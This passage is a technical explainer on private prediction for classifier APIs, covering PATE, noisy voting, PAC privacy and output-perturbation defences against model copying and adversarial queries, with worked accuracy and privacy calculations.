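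The original system used Laplace noise, which produces large values fairly often. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* describes its successor, which uses Gaussian noise, so the union bound applies. Suppose 250 teachers cast 150, 60 and 40 votes for three classes, and σ = 40. The leading class is ahead by 90 and 110 votes, and the difference between two noise draws has a standard deviation of about 56.6. The class with 60 votes overtakes the leader with probability 5.6%, and the class with 40 votes does so with probability 2.6%, so the noise changes the winner at most 8.2% of the time. The exact figure is 7.4%.

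These percentages compare the noisy vote with the noiseless one. The provider also loses accuracy by training each teacher on a small part of the data. Adding teachers increases the vote counts, so the vote can tolerate more noise, but each teacher then learns from fewer examples.

### Why more queries need more noise

Every answer reveals a little, and the privacy costs add up. The 2018 paper measures the cost with Rényi differential privacy, a variant whose costs are easy to sum. One Gaussian vote costs at most λ/σ², where λ is a number above 1 that the analyst may choose, so k votes cost at most kλ/σ². Converting back to ordinary differential privacy adds ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1). With the best choice of λ, the total is

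ε = k/σ² + 2√(k · ln(1/δ)) / σ.

The number of queries k and the noise σ affect ε only through k/σ², so a provider answering four times as many queries at the same ε has to double σ. With σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵, answering 100 queries gives ε = 1.76. The table shows what happens to the 150–60–40 vote if the provider answers more queries at this ε.

| Queries | σ needed | Winner changes (exact) | Union bound |
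|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 126 | 43% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 59% | 86% |

Picking one of the three classes at random would change the winner 67% of the time, so at 10,000 queries the votes hardly matter.

Papernot and colleagues warned from the start that the noise would make the ensemble "useless after a bounded number of queries". They therefore used the ensemble to label only a fixed number of public examples. The provider trains a "student" model on those labels and uses it to answer customers' queries. The student has no direct access to the sensitive data, so its answers add no further privacy loss.

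The formula above also overestimates the privacy loss, because it treats a unanimous vote and a split vote alike. When the teachers nearly all agree, one record could hardly have changed the result. The 2018 paper uses the union bound a second time to derive a smaller privacy loss for queries where the noise is unlikely to change the winner. It also lets the ensemble decline queries on which the teachers disagree. On Glyph, a dataset of characters from 150 classes, this finer analysis gives ε = 0.84 for training one student, whereas the standard accounting would have given 10.14.

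| Task | Labels used | ε | Student accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Glyph | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

These results are much better than the formula that gives every query the same privacy loss would suggest. A prediction API can't fully match them, though, because its customers send hard queries and expect answers. The privacy loss also depends on the votes, so the provider can't say beforehand how many queries a privacy budget will cover. Because the votes come from sensitive data, the provider must also add noise to the computed ε before publishing it.

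### What theory guarantees for one prediction

Dwork and Feldman asked how many training examples a provider needs to answer a single query privately and accurately. Their main theorem assumes two possible labels and examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the query. It also assumes that some rule in a known class labels every example correctly. They measure the richness of the class by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, d is 3.

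To get an error of at most α, the provider trains r = ⌈6 ln(4/α)/ε⌉ models on separate data, each with an error of at most α/4. It then takes a soft majority vote. If one label leads by v votes, the API returns the other label with probability 1/(1 + e^(εv/2)). Changing one model's vote changes the lead by two, so either label's probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

In the accuracy proof, at most a share α/4 of the models are wrong on average, so a third or more of them can be wrong on at most 3α/4 of inputs. On all other inputs, the correct label leads by at least r/3 votes. The soft vote then errs with probability at most e^(−εr/6), and r is chosen to keep this below α/4. The total error is therefore at most α.

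For an error of 5%, the method needs 27 models at ε = 1 and 263 at ε = 0.1. The 5% is error against the true labels, including the models' own mistakes, so it differs from the accuracy drop. Privacy instead increases the amount of data needed. The method needs about d/(εα) examples, ignoring logarithms, and Dwork and Feldman prove that every method needs at least d/(32εα).

Without the assumption that a perfect rule exists, good models may label many inputs differently, and a majority vote can even reduce accuracy. Dwork and Feldman's alternative averages the votes, adds Laplace noise and uses the result as the probability of returning label 1. Its accuracy comes within α of that of the best rule in the class, but it needs about d/(εα³) examples. Halving α therefore multiplies the data needed by eight, compared with two when a perfect rule exists.

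A better guarantee is possible for one simple class, cut-offs on a line such as "approve if the score is at least a". About 12 ln(2/α)/(αε) examples are enough, or 886 for α = 5% and ε = 1. The average error is then at most e^ε times the sum of α and the best cut-off's error. For the same α and ε, that limit is 13.6% if a perfect cut-off exists. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on the number of possible cut-offs, whereas a provider publishing an ε-private model would need more examples as that number grew.

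These figures are for one query. If a provider divides ε = 1 evenly among 100 queries, each gets 0.01, and the number of models needed rises from 27 to 2,630. With more careful accounting, the data needed for T queries grows in proportion to d√T. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) reduces the dependence on T, with a data requirement of roughly d^3.5 · (log T)^3.5, provided that the queries don't depend on earlier answers. The method uses the privacy budget only for hard queries, where the models split nearly evenly. It answers a hard query with a random label and then makes every model agree with that label from then on. Each such step has at least an even chance of ruling out half of the remaining ways to label the queries, which limits the number of hard queries.

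The result matters more for theory than for today's APIs. With every hidden constant set to one and d = 10, the new bound requires less data than d√T only after about 10¹⁶ queries. Against attackers who do adapt their queries, Yan has a comparable result only for halfspaces, rules that split the input space in two with a flat surface.

### Noise only near the decision boundary

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, adapt the definition of differential privacy to protect a two-class model's decision boundary, the surface in input space where its label switches. An attacker who sees only labels can copy a model by searching for this surface with pairs of similar inputs. Under boundary differential privacy, the provider picks a distance Δ, randomises the label of any query closer than Δ to the boundary, and returns all other labels unchanged.

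To check whether a query is in the zone, the provider moves each of its features up and down by Δ and sees whether the label changes. This takes two extra model runs per feature, or 218 for the census records in the experiments, which have 109 features each.

Inside the zone the provider flips the label with some probability f. Suppose an attacker sees the same label for two queries in the zone. Their true labels match if the provider flipped both or neither, which has probability f² + (1 − f)², and differ if it flipped exactly one, which has probability 2f(1 − f). The definition allows the ratio of these two to be at most e^ε. Solving for f gives

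f = ½ − √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε),

which is 46.5% at ε = 0.01, 38.8% at ε = 0.1 and 22.2% at ε = 0.64.

If a share s of queries falls in the zone, the expected share of changed labels is f · s. With only two classes, changing a wrong label makes it right, so accuracy drops by less: f · s · (2a − 1), where a is the clean model's accuracy inside the zone. With a tenth of queries in the zone, ε = 0.01 and a = 70%, 4.6% of labels change and accuracy falls by 1.9 points. The provider stores each answer and reuses it if a customer repeats the query.

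Zheng and colleagues tested this on two datasets, mushrooms and census incomes, each with a logistic regression and a small neural network. At Δ = 1/8 and ε = 0.01, agreement after 20,000 queries was above 80% in three of the four cases, and lower for logistic regression on the census data. By the formula, 80% agreement means 43% of the queries were in the zone. The queries seem to have come from the simulated attack, which looks for the boundary, so ordinary customers should see fewer flips. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced agreement by about 5 percentage points, while widening Δ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced it by about 10. This fits the formula, because the flip probability changes little over that range of ε, but a wider zone can contain many more queries.

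The definition used by Zheng and colleagues covers only pairs of answers, so its guarantee is weaker than their claim that no number of queries will reveal the boundary within the zone. An attacker could send 10,000 slightly different inputs from a small patch on one side of the boundary. At ε = 0.01, about 5,350 of the answers would give the true label, far more than the 5,000 or so that coin flips would give.

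### The 2020 comparison with private training

The alternative to private prediction is private training, which adds noise while the model learns. The trained model can then answer any number of queries without further privacy loss. Van der Maaten and Hannun (2020) compared the two experimentally in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*. They tested three training methods, which added noise to the weights, the loss function or each training step (DP-SGD), and two prediction methods, which added noise to the logits or used Dwork and Feldman's soft vote. They ran every experiment 100 times.

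With linear models on MNIST, at ε = 1 and δ = 0, a vote of 256 models was the most accurate method for small numbers of predictions. Above about 80 predictions, adding noise to the loss function was more accurate. With δ = 10⁻⁵, two of the training methods did at least as well as voting at every number of predictions. Adding noise to the logits, which has a privacy proof only for linear models, did poorly throughout.

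The CIFAR-10 comparison used a ResNet-20 network, which scored 86.6% without privacy, and a vote of 16 such networks. At ε = 1, DP-SGD became more accurate than the vote after about five predictions. This happened so soon because the vote gets noisier as the number of predictions, B, grows: each class wins with probability proportional to e^(votes · ε/B). If all 16 networks vote for the same one of ten classes, the vote returns that class 73% of the time for B = 5, but only 35% of the time for B = 10. (Dwork and Feldman's proof uses half that exponent, which would make the vote even noisier.) Neither approach was close to usable, since for ten predictions, even at ε = 5, the best private model was at least 30% worse than the non-private one.

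Van der Maaten and Hannun attributed the poor performance of private prediction mainly to crude accounting, which counts the worst-case privacy loss for every answer. They suggested PATE's finer analysis as one remedy.

### Noise sized by disagreement

*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) replaces differential privacy with a different guarantee, PAC privacy. Small changes in the training data usually don't change a model's predicted labels, but voting under differential privacy adds the same noise whether or not a prediction is stable. Their method measures how stable each prediction is and adds noise only to the unstable ones.

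The provider draws 128 random subsets of its training records, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and trains a model on each subset. It picks one subset at random, keeps the choice secret, and answers all queries with the model trained on that subset. An attacker guessing whether a given record was in the chosen subset starts with a 50% chance of being right. The guarantee, called PAC (probably approximately correct) privacy, limits the mutual information between the secret choice and all the answers, which is a measure of how much the answers reveal about the choice. A theorem converts any such limit B into a ceiling on the success of every possible attack. For membership inference and small B, the ceiling is about 50% plus √(B/2).

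For each query, the provider runs all 128 models and writes each prediction as a vector with a 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere. It adds Gaussian noise to the chosen model's vector, only in directions in which the 128 vectors vary, and returns the class with the highest score. When the vectors vary in a single direction, with variance λ, a budget of b for the query requires noise of variance λ/(2b).

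If all the models agree, λ is zero and the provider releases the label unchanged, however small the budget. If 127 models predict cat and one predicts fox, the noise changes the label on the first query with probability 2% at b = 2⁻⁴, 31% at 2⁻⁸ and 45% at 2⁻¹². At still smaller budgets, cat and fox are almost equally likely. Accuracy therefore can't fall much below what the provider would get by answering the unanimous queries exactly and, on the others, picking at random among the labels that some model predicted.

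Attackers learn from each answer, so after each one the provider re-estimates what an attacker could infer and sizes the next noise accordingly. Zhu and colleagues prove that the total leakage is then at most the sum of the budgets, even if the attacker bases each query on the previous answers.

The per-query budgets tested go down to 2⁻³². Each row of the table below uses a budget that limits the success rate of membership inference to at most about 73.1% after the stated number of queries, the same limit that differential privacy with ε = 1 implies.

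| Queries answered | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.7% | 77.7% |
| 28 | 93.5% | 75.6% |
| 454 | 88.4% | 58.4% |
| about 7,000 | 87.9% | 56.3% |
| about 477 million | 87.8% | 56.1% |

Accuracy falls as the noise on contested queries grows, then reaches a floor, because the answers to those queries are already close to random and the answers to unanimous ones never change. The total loss of accuracy is still considerable. An ordinary model trained on all the records scores 97.4% on CIFAR-10 and 84.0% on CIFAR-100. Training on half of them lowers this to 95.8% and 77.8%, and the noise accounts for the rest of the loss. A provider also has to run 128 models for every query. On a two-class task with less stable predictions, judging whether film reviews are positive, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 69.1%.

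Zhu and colleagues compared this with PATE's Gaussian vote, set to the same membership ceiling. They gave the vote up-to-date accounting and let it use the best number of teachers without counting that choice toward its privacy loss. Its accuracy still fell to random guessing on all six datasets as the number of queries grew, which the √k rule predicts. The comparison with private training depends on whether that training uses public data. The best differentially private training from scratch that they cite reaches 72.3% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 43.3% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 3, well below the PAC-private figures. With a model first trained on public ImageNet images, private training reaches 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, and it can answer unlimited queries.

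### What each guarantee protects

Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee than PAC privacy, even when both are set to the same membership ceiling. Differential privacy covers every possible training set and every record in it, including the most unusual one, and needs no assumption about how the provider collected the data. PAC privacy holds on average over the random choice among the 128 subsets, and only if the attacker has no other information about that choice.

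The difference between a mutual-information budget and differential privacy matters most for rare but severe leaks. A system that usually reveals nothing might occasionally publish which subset the provider chose, revealing ln 128, or about 4.85 units of mutual information. A total budget of 0.11, which gives the 73.1% ceiling, would allow this about 2.3% of the time. Differential privacy with δ = 10⁻⁵ would allow it about once in 100,000 times. The mechanism of Zhu and colleagues does not leak in this way, but their guarantee alone would not rule it out.

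Both guarantees protect training records but leave the model open to copying. PATE depends on this, since its student is a copy trained on the ensemble's answers. Zhu and colleagues trained a student on answers to 210,000 unlabelled public images, keeping only the 40% of labels that passed a reliability test. The student scored 91.9% on CIFAR-10, while the service it learned from scored 87.8%. Boundary differential privacy instead makes the model's boundary harder to locate, but a query outside the zone around that boundary gets the clean label, with no limit on what the label reveals about a training record.

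## Can the cost of a deliberately aimed perturbation be known in advance?

A provider that wants to stop copying can work out which change to the scores would most mislead a surrogate, and make that change. The survival formula for Gaussian noise does not apply to this perturbation because it is not random. The provider can still assess the accuracy loss in advance, either by capping the size of the change, which limits how many labels could flip, or by computing the changes on a validation set and counting the flips.

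### What a distance budget guarantees

Many of these defences keep the served vector q within an ℓ1 distance ε of the clean vector p. Suppose class a is on top. For a rival b to draw level, a's loss and b's gain must together cover the gap pₐ − p_b. No class can gain or lose more than half the ℓ1 distance, so a label can change only if its probability margin is at most ε. Hence

accuracy drop ≤ share of inputs that the clean model gets right with a probability margin of at most ε.

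The vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has a margin of 0.3. Moving 0.15 from the first class to the second gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), a tie, at an L1 distance of exactly 0.3. With a smaller budget the label is safe, and with a larger one some perturbation changes it. If we know only the budget, we can't improve the condition.

To use the bound, a provider needs a labelled validation set and the model's clean scores on it. If the model gets 800 of 1,000 images right, and 60 of those 800 have a margin of 0.2 or less, no defence with ε = 0.2 can reduce accuracy on the 1,000 images by more than 6 percentage points.

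At ε = 1 the bound guarantees only that accuracy won't fall below zero, because no probability margin exceeds 1 and every correct input therefore counts as a possible loss. Even a completely certain answer, (1, 0, 0), can be moved to a tie at (0.5, 0.5, 0). Published tests include distances this large. The comparison tables in *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) allow defences an average distance of up to 1.0, which the paper calls "a conservatively large value".

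An ℓ1 distance of 1 can also leave accuracy unchanged. Orekondy and colleagues tested an API that returns only the top-1 label, which is equivalent to returning a vector with a 1 for that class and 0 elsewhere. On datasets with many classes, this moved the scores by an ℓ1 distance of about 1 ± 0.5, but it can't change the top label. Because the same distance can also allow a total loss of accuracy, Tang and colleagues impose a separate rule on the top label.

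For budgets below 1, the bound depends on how confident the model is. If the top class leads the runner-up by g logits, the probability margin is at most tanh(g/2), or 0.46 for a lead of one logit. Ullah and Khojasteh report that 13.4% of inputs have a lead below one logit on CIFAR-100, 9.4% on Tiny-ImageNet (small photos in 200 classes) and 2.4% on CIFAR-10. A defence with a budget of 0.46 can therefore change at least those shares of the labels. On CIFAR-10, where the median top probability is above 0.99999, a defence cannot change at least half of the labels at any budget up to 0.9999, but this guarantee no longer holds at ε = 1.

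A budget on the average distance is much weaker than a budget on each answer. An average of 0.1 allows a defence to move a tenth of the inputs by 1.0 and leave the rest unchanged, which could change every label in that tenth. The defence could instead change a fifth of all labels if a fifth of the inputs had margins of 0.5 or less. Mazeika and colleagues report average distances of this kind, taken over the attacker's queries rather than the images on which they measure the provider's accuracy.

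### When the form of the perturbation is known

The margin bound covers the worst possible use of the budget, but a particular defence may do less harm. Orekondy and colleagues try to turn the surrogate's training gradient, the direction in which each answer changes the surrogate's weights, as far as possible. Their solver tries vectors that put all the probability on one class, picks the one that turns the gradient most, and mixes it with the clean vector.

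*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) defines the perturbed output as (1 − α) times the clean vector plus α times the poison vector. For another class to overtake the top class, the poison must shift the difference between them by at least (1 − α) times the clean margin, and it can shift it by at most α. The label can therefore change only if the margin is at most α/(1 − α). At α = 0.2 that limit is 0.25, whereas the general bound would have to allow for a distance of up to 0.4. From α = 0.5 upwards, the limit is at least 1, the largest possible margin, so no label is guaranteed to stay the same.

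Mazeika and colleagues choose a direction in which to push the surrogate's weights, then score each class by how much adding probability to it pushes the weights that way. Their algorithm adds ε/2 to the highest-scoring class and takes the same total from the lowest-scoring classes, emptying each before moving to the next. They prove that no other perturbation within the budget ε pushes the surrogate further in the chosen direction.

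Suppose the clean vector is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for cat, fox and dog. If fox is the most valuable class and cat the least, the label reaches a tie at ε = 0.3, as in the worst case. If fox is the most valuable and dog the least, the algorithm first uses up dog's 0.1, and the tie comes at ε = 0.4. If cat is the most valuable, the label never changes. The margin is 0.3 in all three cases, so it can't by itself determine whether the label changes or at what ε.

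Neither of these two papers proves a limit on the accuracy drop. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* describes prediction poisoning as "accuracy-constrained", meaning that the provider raises α as long as accuracy on familiar inputs stays above a chosen floor. Mazeika and colleagues compare defences at settings where the provider's error has risen by 1, 2 or 5 points, and separately at average distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. They use both scales because either can mislead. For example, a provider can flatten all its scores without changing a label, which leaves accuracy unchanged but destroys most of the information in the scores. One older defence, Reverse Sigmoid, did so well on accuracy and so badly on distance that they left it out of the accuracy comparison.

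### Antidistillation sampling for classifiers

Ullah and Khojasteh predict the accuracy drop from one aimed defence, antidistillation sampling, for every strength at once. Savani and colleagues proposed this defence for language models in 2025. To adapt it to a classifier, the provider trains a small proxy model that stands in for the attacker's surrogate. The provider measures how far the proxy's probabilities differ from its own model's on a held-out tenth of the training data, and finds the direction in which changing the proxy's weights would increase that difference fastest. It then saves two copies of the proxy, one moved a small step h in that direction and the other moved the same step the opposite way.

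For each query the provider runs both copies. Write p₊(y) and p₋(y) for the probabilities they give to class y. The penalty on that class is

Δ(y) = (ln p₊(y) − ln p₋(y)) / 2h.

A positive Δ(y) means that a surrogate trained to give y more probability on this input would become a worse copy. The provider adds λΔ(y) to the logarithm of each clean probability and applies softmax, so a positive Δ raises the class's served probability, despite the name "penalty". λ sets the strength of the defence, and at λ = 0 the API returns the clean vector. The two copies are fixed in advance, so each query needs two extra runs of a small model and no gradient calculation.

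### The strength at which a label flips

Softmax preserves the differences between log-scores, so the effect on the label is simple to calculate. Let gⱼ be the clean gap between the top class and rival j, in logits, and let cⱼ be the rival's penalty minus the top class's penalty. At strength λ the gap has become gⱼ − λcⱼ. If cⱼ is positive, the rival draws level at λ = gⱼ/cⱼ. The input's flip threshold λ* is the smallest of these values:

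λ* = min gⱼ / cⱼ, over all rivals with cⱼ > 0.

If no rival has a positive cⱼ, the label never changes.

In the photo example, the logits were 4.0 for cat, 3.0 for fox and 1.0 for dog. Suppose the penalties are −0.5, 1.5 and 7.0. Fox gains on cat at 2 logits per unit of λ and would draw level at λ = 0.5. Dog starts 3 logits behind cat but gains at 7.5 per unit, so it draws level at λ = 0.4. The flip threshold is therefore 0.4, and above it the served label changes from cat to dog, although dog was originally the least likely class.

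The gap between the original top class and each rival changes at a constant rate as λ rises, so a rival that has overtaken the top class stays ahead of it. Each input therefore has one threshold, λ*, at which its predicted label first changes. The share of inputs with λ* ≤ λ, which Ullah and Khojasteh call F(λ), is the share of labels that the defence changes at strength λ. A provider can compute F(λ) for every λ from a single pass over its validation images, without true labels and before anyone trains a surrogate.

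With true labels, the count can be limited to inputs that the clean model got right. Once a correct label flips, it stays wrong as λ increases, so the share of all inputs that were correct and have λ* ≤ λ is exactly L, the share that go from right to wrong. The accuracy drop is L − G, where G is the share that go from wrong to right. The count leaves out G, so the predicted drop is slightly too high.

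### Predicted and measured drops

Ullah and Khojasteh tested the method on three image classifiers. They trained two from scratch, a ResNet-110 with 71.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-56 with 92.7% on CIFAR-10. The third, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, had 80.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. The proxies were much smaller networks, ResNet-20 for the CIFAR datasets and ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet. They ran each configuration with three random seeds at strengths from 0 to 3, and extended the CIFAR runs to a strength of 10.

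The last column below is the predicted drop minus the measured drop. In the last two rows, the provider also softened the scores by dividing the logits by a temperature of 4.

| Dataset | Strength λ | Predicted drop (points) | Measured drop (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 34.9 | 33.3 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 69.8 | 69.0 | 0.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2 | 33.2 | 31.4 | 1.8 |
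| CIFAR-100, softened | 0.2 | 26.9 | 25.1 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, softened | 0.2 | 30.1 | 29.1 | 1.0 |

All the differences are positive, as they must be if they measure G. On Tiny-ImageNet, the difference of 1.8 points means the defence corrected about one in eleven of the model's mistakes. At the strongest settings, from λ = 3 to λ = 10 on the CIFAR datasets, the prediction was within 0.6 points of the measurement. At these settings the penalty largely determines the served label, and it rarely favours the true class.

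The close match is weaker evidence than it appears, because Ullah and Khojasteh computed the thresholds on the evaluation set, with the same model and proxy that produced the served answers. On a fixed set of images, the prediction can differ from the measurement only by G and rounding error, so the agreement mostly confirms the calculation. A provider could remove even the small overestimate by computing the served label for each validation image and checking it against the true one, but the thresholds cover every strength in one pass. How well the curve predicts accuracy on future queries depends on whether their margins and penalties are similar to those of the evaluation images.

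### Why a quarter of the labels cost 12 points

At λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-100, the defence changed 26.1% of labels and lowered accuracy by 12.2 points. The threshold counts narrow down which labels changed. Ullah and Khojasteh's predictions were within about 1 to 2 points of the measured drop at every strength, so G, the share of inputs that went from wrong to right, was at most about 2 points. Between 12.2% and 14.2% of all inputs therefore went from right to wrong. The remaining changes, 11.9% to 13.9% of all inputs, were to images the model had already misclassified.

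The defence changed 17 to 20% of the model's correct labels and 41 to 48% of its wrong ones. About half of all the changes did not reduce accuracy.

Wrong labels flip more easily because their margins are narrower and the penalty takes no account of margins. It pushes near-ties about as hard as confident answers. On CIFAR-100, a tenth of the inputs have a margin below 0.7 logits, half are below 5.5, and a tenth are above 15. Ullah and Khojasteh measured how fast the most strongly favoured rival gains on the top class as λ increases. The median was 17.4 logits per unit of λ, and the rate's rank correlation with the margin was only 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

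Dividing those two medians (5.5 by 17.4) gives an estimate that the typical label would flip at about λ = 0.3, but the actual median threshold is 0.91. The estimate is too low because the class that the perturbation favours most is rarely the runner-up. On 98% of CIFAR-100 inputs it is outside the model's top five, so its score is much further below that of the top class. On CIFAR-10, where this happens for only 63% of inputs, the same division gives 0.88 and the true median is 1.09. A provider that estimated the accuracy loss from margins and average pushes alone would therefore expect labels to flip at a smaller λ than they do.

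### From no visible effect to collapse

Each dataset's thresholds are spread roughly evenly around their median on a logarithmic scale. F(λ) therefore stays near zero over a long range of strengths, then rises steeply and levels off.

Ullah and Khojasteh call the first part the inert window. It ends where 5% of labels have changed, at λ = 0.12 on CIFAR-100 and 0.30 on CIFAR-10. Within it, the accuracy of both the provider's model and the attacker's surrogate stayed within 1 to 2 points of the undefended level. The more confident model has the wider window because its margins are larger. Despite the name, some accuracy is lost within the window. On CIFAR-100 the drop passes one point at λ = 0.066, about halfway through.

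The accuracy loss rises steeply between about λ = 0.35 and λ = 1, so roughly tripling the strength increases the loss from a few points to tens of points. ADS-C, the capped version of the defence, avoids this by limiting λ separately for each input. Tiny-ImageNet shows the same pattern at greater strengths, with accuracy dropping by 1.7 points at λ = 0.5, 9.0 at λ = 1 and 46.7 at λ = 3.

A temperature moves the whole curve. Providers have a reason to soften the scores of overconfident models before applying the penalty. On the median CIFAR-10 input, the nine losing classes share less than a millionth of the probability, and even a large relative change to such tiny numbers is invisible to a surrogate. Dividing all the logits by a temperature τ gives those classes more probability, and it never changes a label by itself. But it also divides every gap by τ, while the penalty, which comes from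 the proxy, stays the same. Every flip threshold therefore falls by a factor of τ:

share of labels changed at strength λ and temperature τ = F(τλ).

A defence at λ = 0.2 and τ = 4 should thus change exactly as many labels as one at λ = 0.8 without softening. The measured drops fit this. The rows for 0.8 and 1.4 in the table come from runs with τ = 4, and the others from runs without softening.

| τλ | Accuracy drop, CIFAR-100 (points) | Accuracy drop, CIFAR-10 (points) |
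|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 11.3 |
| 0.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |
| 1.4 | 45.0 | 56.3 |
| 3 | 64.0 | 77.6 |
| 10 | 70.2 | 86.7 |

The drop in accuracy grows smoothly with the product τλ, whatever combination of τ and λ the provider uses. At the bottom of the table, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy is 6.0%, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

Ullah and Khojasteh misapply their rule in their example of a "typical" softened CIFAR-100 input, which they say flips at λ = 0.022. They divide the input's margin over the runner-up by the push on the most favoured rival, which is usually a different class from the runner-up. Applied correctly, the rule gives a median threshold at τ = 4 of 0.91/4, or about 0.23, ten times higher.

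### Defences against adversarial queries

Providers also aim perturbations at attackers who search for adversarial inputs. Such an attacker makes small changes to an image and keeps those that shrink the gap between the top two scores. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) choose the served scores so that the gap appears to shrink in directions that don't help the attacker. A numerical solver looks for such scores within an ℓ1 budget of 0.5, and the provider then rescales them to sum to one.

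The solver occasionally puts a different class on top. When that happens, the provider swaps the served scores of that class and the original top class, so the label is always the clean one. The defence's only accuracy guarantee comes from this swap and needs no further proof. The paper's theorems concern how many steps an attacker needs and how often the attacker misjudges whether a change helped.

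Javeri and colleagues compared the method with four others on 1,000 test images per dataset. The first adds a little noise to the input image, not the output. The second adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to the logits. The third multiplies all the logits by one random number between 0.5 and 10. The fourth, AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers), adjusts the logits so that the score gap follows a misleading curve. The last two columns give the ℓ1 distance between clean and served scores on 1,000 ImageNet images.

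| Defence | Drop, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Drop, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Drop, ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Average ℓ1 | Largest ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the image | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 1.03 |
| Noise on the logits | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.26 | 1.77 |
| Random scaling of the logits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.74 |
| AAA | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.60 |
| Gradient Confusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.25 |

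One image in 1,000 is 0.1 points of accuracy, so AAA loses between zero and three images. Random scaling and Gradient Confusion are certain in advance to lose none. Random scaling multiplies every logit by the same positive number, which can't change their order, and Gradient Confusion's swap restores any label that the solver changes. For noise on the logits, a provider can calculate the expected accuracy exactly with the survival formula. The formula doesn't cover noise on the image, because that noise passes through the whole network before it reaches the scores.

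The ℓ1 distances would have been poor predictors of these costs. On average, Gradient Confusion moves the scores more than twice as far as noise on the logits does, yet it loses no accuracy. All five defences also moved some answers by more than 1, a distance at which the margin bound guarantees nothing.

Gradient Confusion also exceeded its own distance limit of 0.5, with an average distance of 0.58 and a maximum of 1.25. Part of the excess comes from rescaling the scores after the solver has applied the limit. If the solver's scores are non-negative and within the limit, rescaling can raise the distance to at most 1.0, and the swap can't increase it. On some images, then, the solver must have exceeded the limit or returned negative scores. A provider that relies on a distance limit for its accuracy bound should measure the distance on the vector that the API returns.

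## When can a provider promise that no predicted label will change?

A provider can keep every predicted label by comparing the clean and perturbed scores and restoring the original top class whenever it has changed. Gradient Confusion does this by swapping two scores after its solver finishes. The method works as long as the clean scores have no tie for the top class and the provider checks the same vector that the API returns.

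Researchers call some defences label-preserving because the calculation guarantees that the predicted label will not change. They also use the term for defences whose formula usually keeps the label, where the evidence is that accuracy hardly changed on a test set.

### Reverse Sigmoid, 2018

Early defences against copying kept the top class but revealed less information, either by rounding the scores or by returning only the highest few. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) instead proposes returning a full set of scores that would mislead anyone training a surrogate. It requires the class with the highest clean probability to have a served probability at least as high as any other.

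The perturbation that most increases a surrogate's training loss would destroy nearly all the information in the scores. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with a smooth formula, Reverse Sigmoid. A class with clean probability p gets the score

p − β · (s(γ · ln(p/(1−p))) − ½),

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), β sets the size of the change and γ its shape. The provider then rescales the scores to sum to one. Large probabilities come down and small ones go up.

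This formula does not include the label rule, and strong settings can violate the rule. Suppose four classes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 and one in a million, with β = 1 and γ = 0.2. The top class then scores 0.420 and the one-in-a-million class scores 0.441, so the least likely class becomes the served label. For β up to 1 and γ below 1, the label can change only if the top class has a probability below 0.5.

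At small β, the predicted label cannot change. Tang and colleagues used values from 0.008 to 0.21, depending on the dataset, with γ = 0.2. At those settings the top class always stays ahead, and they measured no loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues' own report that the protected model's accuracy stayed "almost intact" is a measurement, not a guarantee.

### Prediction poisoning with a label rule, 2019

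The main version of the defence by Orekondy and colleagues limits only the distance between clean and served scores, so labels can change. Their MAD-argmax variant keeps the top class. Both versions mix the clean score vector with a poison vector, but MAD-argmax uses only poison vectors in which the original top class scores at least as high as every other class.

For a clean vector of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the four candidate poisons are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). None of them gives a rival class more probability than the top class, so if the poison has weight α in the served vector, the served margin is at least (1 − α) times the clean margin. The label therefore cannot change for any α below 1, whichever candidate the search picks. This guarantee holds even when there are too many candidates to try. The number doubles with each added class, reaching 512 for ten classes and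 about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100.

At α = 1 the API returns the poison itself, which can have a tie for the top score. In this example, the vector (½, ½, 0) is an ℓ1 distance of 0.4 from the clean vector, so a provider with a budget of 0.4 or more could pick it as the poison. The API would then return equal scores for the first two classes, and the label would depend on how the customer's software breaks ties.

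### MemGuard, 2019

In *MemGuard*, a defence against membership inference, Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019) required that the predicted label stay the same for every query. They argued that changing even 1% of labels could be intolerable in finance or healthcare.

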